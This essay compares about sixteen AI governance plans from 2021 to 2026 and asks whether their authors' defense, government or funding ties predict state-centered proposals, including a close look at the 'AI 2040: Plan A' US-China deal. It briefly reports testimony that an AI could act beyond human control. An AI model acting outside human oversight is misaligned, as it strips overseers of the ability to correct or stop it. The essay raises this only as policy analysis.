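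In 2023 the Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* counted mentions of 33 think tanks in articles about American arms and the war in Ukraine, published over 11 months in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Think tanks with defense money received 1,064 of the 1,247 mentions, or 85 percent, about seven times as many as the 147 for those without it. The rest went to think tanks that hadn't disclosed their donors.

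Most of that gap reflects the number of think tanks in each group. Quincy could identify the donors of 27 think tanks, and 21 of them took defense money. Those 21 averaged about 51 mentions each, and the other six averaged about 25. The lower average depends heavily on Human Rights Watch, which had 118 of that group's 147 mentions. Without it, the remaining five averaged about six. The comparison depends too much on one organization to support a general rule.

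The count also measures whom journalists quote, not why the analysts held their views. To examine those reasons, Quincy read the ten latest publications on Ukraine from each of the leading think tanks. Think tanks with substantial defense funding more often recommended sending weapons. The Carnegie Endowment, which gets less than 1 percent of its income from defense contractors, mostly wrote about Russian politics, and Human Rights Watch documented war crimes.

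Selection, in which an organization's existing views determine who funds it, is at least as plausible an explanation here as donor influence. Human Rights Watch refuses money from industries it investigates, so its mission explains both its donors and its subject matter. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave up defense funding in 2023, possibly because its leaders had already changed their minds about military spending. Quincy saw signs of new independence in Heritage's willingness to confront contractors, but the same change of mind could explain that too. Quincy says it found a correlation and did not establish a cause.

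Newer work has mostly improved the records of who pays. According to a 2021 survey of nuclear funding in Responsible Statecraft, nobody knew how the money had affected the research, partly because few think tanks say which donor paid for which project. Quincy's 2025 tracker is far more complete, but it still lists gifts to whole institutions, and the brief warns that none of its data "implies any sort of causation." Toh and Ayoub, who traced contracts and appointments up to early 2026, also show who stood to gain but did not test whether anyone's advice changed.

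To separate influence from selection, a researcher would need to compare the same author's work before and after the money arrived or a donor read it. Leaked emails sometimes make this possible. In 2016 CNAS got $250,000 for a private study of whether the United Arab Emirates should join an agreement that limits exports of missiles and drones. According to emails reported by The Intercept and cited in a 2025 Quincy Institute brief, the head of CNAS sent the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The ambassador later praised the study. The emails show that he helped choose the question, but there is no version written without his involvement to compare the study with.

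Two other cases in the brief come closer. The Center for American Progress had received more than $500,000 a year from the Emirates, a Saudi ally. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the center drafted a statement calling for consequences, then published a milder one after an internal email exchange. The draft shows that its writers were willing to go further, but not that money stopped them. At the Atlantic Council, the same Emirati ambassador commented on a draft report about American policy toward Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes and kept her main argument. No comparable drafts of the AI plans have become public.

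## Do the ties predict the plans?

Many authors of government-centered plans have worked for the government, taken its money or written under its orders. People draw three different conclusions from this:

- Ties predict whether a plan puts the state at its center.
- Ties predict which tool a plan chooses, such as chip controls, a national project or the threat of sabotage.
- Ties cause authors to write the plans they do.

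Comparing plans can test the two claims about prediction. Testing the claim about causes requires other evidence, such as what the same people wrote before and after they entered government.

### Why the best-known examples prove little

The NSCAI, the USCC and Schmidt come up in almost any discussion of the security establishment's plans for AI, and all three gave the state a leading role. This isn't strong evidence that the ties predict the plans, because people find these examples by looking for government-centered plans from insiders.

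Suppose there are 200 plans, 40 by authors with ties and 160 by authors without, and half the plans in each group are government-centered. Ties then don't predict whether a plan is government-centered. But someone who collects only government-centered plans by authors with ties will have 20 plans, and every author in that sample will favor state action. The sample leaves out the other 20 plans by authors with ties and the 80 government-centered plans by authors without them.

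Real searches have a milder version of this problem. A retired general who thinks the government should leave AI companies alone has no plan for the state to carry out, so his article is unlikely to turn up in a search for national security plans.

### Sixteen plans, half of them by outsiders

A fairer comparison has to include plans by outsiders and plans that give the state a smaller role. The 16 plans compared here date from 2021 to 2026. Eight have an author or publisher with a clear tie to the defense and policy establishment. Seven of those are the NSCAI's report, the USCC's 2024 recommendation, the Hoover Institution paper by Zelikow and his coauthors, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Gladstone AI's report for the State Department, Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, and the recommendations by Fist and colleagues, including Khan, who served in the Biden administration.

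The eighth, from RAND, is the hardest to classify. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper on AGI and national security, which Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, summarized for a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that March. Mitre had spent more than a decade in the Defense Department, according to a biography from NSI (2025), a research company that hosted him for a talk with the same title. He told the senators that AGI might cause five problems:

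- One country could suddenly get a "wonder weapon," such as a cyberattack that leaves its victim unable to strike back.
- The balance of power could shift toward the countries that adopt AGI best, even if others invented it.
- People without expertise could learn from an AI how to make dangerous weapons.
- An AI could act on its own, beyond human control.
- The race itself could cause a war if a government misjudged how close its rival was.

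Mitre expected companies to build AGI. He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers, and he suggested using the five problems to judge the Pentagon's next defense strategy. His testimony was entirely about the government, but he didn't propose a license, a treaty or a national project.

Aschenbrenner's essays and the halt favored by Barnett and Scher are two of the eight plans by authors with few or no ties. The other six are:

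- *Governance of superintelligence*, from May 2023, in which three leaders of OpenAI proposed an international agency that could inspect and audit the most advanced projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.
- The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, in which the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models.
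- "Defensive acceleration," which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in November 2023. He wanted heavy investment in technologies that protect people. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.
- A May 2024 article in the journal *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and two dozen coauthors, mostly academics, who wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable models and halt their development.
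- *AI as Normal Technology*, from April 2025, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor preferred making society more resilient to restricting who can have AI.
- AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, which recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence.

The table uses the three questions about building, enforcement and threats. A plan counts as government-centered if states build the systems or enforce the limits. The first tally counts "partly" as "no".

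| Plan | Tie | Do states build? | Do states enforce limits? | Is a rival state the main threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | Mandate, careers | No | Yes | Yes |
| USCC, 2024 | Mandate, careers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zelikow and coauthors | Careers | No | Yes | Partly |
| Gladstone AI | Commission, career | No | Yes | No |
| Mitre and Predd | Career, funding | No | No | Partly |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Schmidt's posts, Wang's contracts | No | Yes | Yes |
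| Mazarr | Funding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fist and colleagues | Khan's career | No | Partly | No |
| OpenAI's leaders | None known in 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Few in 2023 | No | No | No |
| Buterin | None known | No | No | No |
| Aschenbrenner | None known | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio and coauthors | Few | No | Yes | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None known | No | No | No |
| Barnett and Scher | None known | No | Yes | No |
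| AI Futures Project | None known | No | Yes | No |

By this count, six of the eight plans with ties are government-centered (75 percent), compared with five of the eight without (63 percent). If someone picked eight of the 16 plans at random and labeled them "ties," that group would contain six or more of the 11 government-centered plans exactly half the time.

### How a few changes alter the result

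Several rows depend on judgment, and a second coder would probably change some of them. These are the most plausible changes, each made on its own:

| Change | Government-centered plans with ties | Government-centered plans with few or no ties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 8 (75%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Count the plans by Mitre and Predd and by Fist and colleagues as government-centered | 8 of 8 (100%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
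| Move *Superintelligence Strategy* to the other group, because its first author never worked in government | 5 of 7 (71%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Move Anthropic's policy to the group with ties, because the head of RAND was then one of the company's trustees | 6 of 9 (67%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Use a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive instead of the company's policy | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

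The last change shows how much the answer depends on which document is used to represent an author. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in AI and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. Barnett and Scher based their national-project scenario partly on his ideas. But Anthropic's policy, published a year before the essay, was about what the company would do by itself, so one frontier developer can supply evidence for either answer.

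The sample isn't random, either. It consists of well-known documents in English, mostly American, picked to include both kinds of author. The second group would have looked much less government-centered if its eight outsiders had come from venture capital, and much more so if they had been campaigners for an AI treaty. A comparison this small can't rule out a moderate link, but it does show that government-centered plans are common among people without ties.

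The last column of the coding table has a larger gap. A rival state is the main threat in four of the eight plans with ties, or six if "partly" counts as yes, and in one of the eight without ties on either count. If the ties were shuffled at random among the 16 plans, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about one time in seven on the stricter count and about one time in 50 on the looser one. Ties may therefore better predict whether a plan treats a rival state as the main threat than whether it turns to government.

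Mandates explain some of this gap, because they left the NSCAI and the USCC little choice about which threat to focus on. A rival state is clearly the main threat in two of the other six plans with ties, compared with one in eight plans by outsiders.

### Ties and the choice of tool

Nearly all of the eight plans with ties propose different things. Even the NSCAI, which wanted tighter chip controls, relied more on spending. It asked for a 40 percent tax credit for investing in chipmaking tools, and an official at the commission said, "Our No. 1 'protect' strategy is to run faster," according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

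The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) changed its top recommendation between 2024 and 2025, though its mandate stayed the same. In 2024 the AGI program came first among 32 recommendations, a total reported by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) instead begins with an economic statecraft agency that would combine the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Treasury's sanctions office and offices from the State and Defense Departments. The agency would also have law enforcement powers and technology for tracking supply chains. Both recommendations concern China and would expand the federal government's role, but they have little else in common.

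Former officials also disagree about the Manhattan Project idea. Schmidt rejected it four months after the USCC proposed it. Mitre's testimony contains an argument for each side: if AGI provided a wonder weapon, whoever got it first would benefit, but military history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Despite its Pentagon funding, RAND has produced some of the sharpest criticism of MAIM.

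Sharing a publisher doesn't make people agree either. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, includes three very different views of a race. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist and former Air Force officer, argues that faster development could make the world more stable by shortening the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, expects a race to end in accidents, misuse or war. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, thinks nuclear deterrence will survive AGI. If he is right, both the national project and MAIM lose much of their purpose, because neither side could use AGI to disarm the other.

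None of the eight plans with ties makes an international halt or slowdown its main proposal, while two of the outsiders' plans do. The sample is small, so this difference may be due to chance. Most of the security professionals surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues supported pursuing agreements on AI weapons, so people with government careers aren't generally opposed to negotiating limits with rivals.

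### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The strongest evidence against a simple link between ties and plans is "AI 2040: Plan A", from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The plan gives governments more to do than the NSCAI's did, yet none of its writers is known to have worked in the security establishment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the nonprofit, was a governance researcher at OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, did safety research at MIRI and founded an advocacy group. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from one large individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity.

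The scenario begins with a race that would fully automate AI research in 2030. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid it. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes how the deal works. He wrote some of the scenario but isn't listed as one of its authors.

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because only a few companies can design or make them.
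2. They find the existing chips from sales records and from the huge amounts of electricity that large data centers use.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers that inspectors from both countries can visit.
4. Companies go on training and selling models, but under a limit on capability that both governments raise at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe, which takes until about 2040.

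The plan estimates that the search will find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If a country had 10 million AI chips (an invented figure), the missing 1.5 percent would be 150,000, enough to train a large model. According to Alexander, the plan estimates that a secret project of this kind would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan doesn't call for a longer wait.

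All AI research would be public, though customers' conversations with AI systems would stay private. One purpose is to let other companies catch up and keep any single firm or president from controlling superintelligence. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which chip controls could not stop. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say to one another would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

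The plan calls for "mutually assured compute destruction," in which the countries would arrange for data centers built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapsed. Companies would build many more data centers during a decade of cooperation. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said a renewed race might then begin with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before, so it would be faster and more dangerous than the race the deal had prevented.

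MAIM and Plan A both rely on the threat to destroy data centers. Under MAIM, a government acts on its own judgment that a rival is bidding for dominance, whereas under Plan A, governments agree to make their data centers vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out 16 months before Plan A, so the resemblance isn't good evidence that two groups reached the same idea independently.

The main objection is familiar from the debate about MAIM. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centers could tempt a country to strike first or react to a false alarm. He also criticizes the idea of putting Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia for treating both host countries as convenient locations instead of governments with their own interests.

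Kokotajlo and his coauthors recommend Plan A but don't expect it to happen. In July 2026 they put the chance of something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thought that even then there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. By October their estimate had fallen to between 3 and 15 percent, according to Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's column. Lawfare also reported that Kokotajlo had revised his estimate. The group gave governments the central role even though it thinks governments will probably fail.

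### Only states can enforce limits

The simplest explanation for Plan A is that AI Futures Project wanted binding limits, which only governments can impose. It doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. A company can restrain itself but not its competitors, and since no government can restrain its rivals' companies, Plan A needs China's cooperation.

If this explanation is right, whether an author turns to states should depend on whether the author wants limits that bind everyone, regardless of career. The outsiders in the comparison fit this well. The five who want such limits all turn to states. The other three are Anthropic, which bound only itself, and Buterin and the pair of Princeton researchers, who put defenses and resilience ahead of restrictions.

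This fit is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that everyone must obey is close to the definition of a law. The explanation is more substantial when it rules out private enforcement, such as insurers refusing to cover reckless developers or chipmakers refusing to supply them. Such measures can help, but a developer could look for another insurer or supplier, and companies that agree to boycott a customer may break antitrust law.

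The need for enforcement also doesn't explain why authors with ties named rival states as threats more often. Someone could want binding limits because of China, terrorists or AI itself.

### Expertise

People who have run export controls or planned for nuclear war may favor state action because they know what it can achieve. If so, their ties would predict their plans because the ties reflect knowledge, and treating them as a source of bias would be a mistake.

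If this explanation is right, insiders should be more specific about how government works, and their views should converge as they learn more. The evidence that they are more specific is fairly good. In its plans for protecting technology, the NSCAI warned that the Commerce, Treasury and State Departments lacked the technical talent to design targeted controls. The USCC's 2025 recommendation names the offices that a new agency should absorb. But Plan A is also very detailed, with more than a dozen supplements, so people can acquire much of this knowledge without holding office.

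There is less sign of convergence, since experienced people disagree about the national project, MAIM and whether AGI would change the nuclear balance. Perhaps nobody can be an expert on a technology that doesn't exist yet. Someone with government expertise may know how to run a licensing office but not whether superintelligence is controllable, and the choice between these plans depends mostly on questions like the second.

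Experience in government can also make people more cautious about state power. Fist and colleagues say policymakers should avoid any new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. They want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage risks and to report incidents, but would leave it to companies to publish what they know about the science of AI progress. Khan's time in government might have taught him this caution, but his six coauthors' views may also explain it.

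### Selection

If institutions mainly attract people who already agree with them, authors should hold their views before they take the job and change them little when they join or leave. If government service changes minds, their writing should shift after they enter government.

Khan's career fits selection, since his views on competition with China look much the same before and after his time in government. Bengio's does too. The British government put him in charge of an international scientific report on AI safety in November 2023, which is why the coding table lists few ties for the *Science* article instead of none. But he and his coauthors had released a first version of their proposals the month before, so the appointment can't have produced them.

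Larsen has been similarly consistent outside government. He has been concerned with AI safety throughout his work at MIRI, his own advocacy group and the AI Futures Project.

Kuiken went from proposing an AGI program in 2024 to promoting a national data strategy in 2026 while he sat on the same commission with the same mandate. Neither selection nor a new tie explains that change. He may have responded to events or to what the commission's staff found.

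Schmidt's record is harder to interpret. He rejected a Manhattan Project for AGI, but that wasn't a reversal, because the NSCAI hadn't proposed one. His concern about China continued after he left the commission, which fits selection but would also fit a lasting effect of his years there.

### Funders

If funders influence the plans, an author's work should change after new money arrives, or groups with different donors should have different plans. Open Philanthropy has funded organizations with quite different plans, which counts against the second prediction.

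The camps also share too many donors for funding to tell them apart. FAR.AI, a technical AI safety research group, raised more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists its main supporters, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, CSET, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a fund supported by the frontier developers' industry group. Between them, these donors have links to MAIM, the chip controls and Plan A. Knowing that one of them had funded an author wouldn't help much in predicting which plan the author preferred.

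Funders may still shape the literature by choosing whom to support, as Egeland and Pelopidas found in research on nuclear weapons. Most of these donors worry about catastrophic risks from AI, which seem to call for a government response. A researcher who thought AI was an ordinary technology would have had a harder time getting a grant from them. Comparing funded authors with each other would miss this effect.

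### The officials being addressed

People who write for officials have a reason to propose things officials can do. If this shapes their plans, the same person would write differently for a different audience, even with the same employer, funder and beliefs.

Plan A includes a proposal for how humanity might divide up other galaxies, including what kind of auction to use. According to Alexander, this was moved from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because of worries that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. The move changed what officials would read first, but not the central deal with China.

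The team then published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and a one-page policy summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, Timewell reported. Rodriguez and Cox noted that by late July he was already saying the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. American legislators can act on that advice more easily than on a plan that begins with a treaty. But Kokotajlo also gave a reason unrelated to his audience: Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones, so slowing American progress would slow China too.

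People with and without ties write for the same readers. Barnett and Scher offered their roughly 400 research questions to the "US National Security community." RAND goes further and has participants play officials. Its AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's most senior members, who have to recommend a response for the US government, according to RAND's account of the method. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes scenarios that begin with an acute crisis for American security or the economy. Participants in such a meeting will naturally propose government action, including those who would have preferred to leave the matter to companies if asked in another setting.

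The two groups in the comparison may therefore look so similar because outsiders adopt the language of the state when they want officials to listen. If so, a count of published plans will understate how much the groups differ in private. The best evidence would be pairs of documents by the same author on the same subject, one written for officials and one for other researchers.

### What would separate the explanations

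To test whether government service changes people's plans, a researcher could compare what they wrote in the two years before they joined with what they wrote in the two years after, and do the same for similar people who never joined. The second group matters because AI progress may be making everyone more favorable to state action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of future officials wrote government-centered plans before they joined the government and 80 percent did afterward. Over the same period, the share among people who never joined rose from 50 to 65 percent. The 10-point gap at the start suggests that people who favored such plans were more likely to become officials. The officials' share then rose by 20 points, compared with 15 for the others, so government service would account for at most about 5 points of the increase.

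Even this would leave some doubt. People may join the government just as their views are changing, and officials usually can't publish freely while they serve. The researcher would also need many more than 16 plans, because even with 20 people in each group, a difference of 5 percentage points is only one person.
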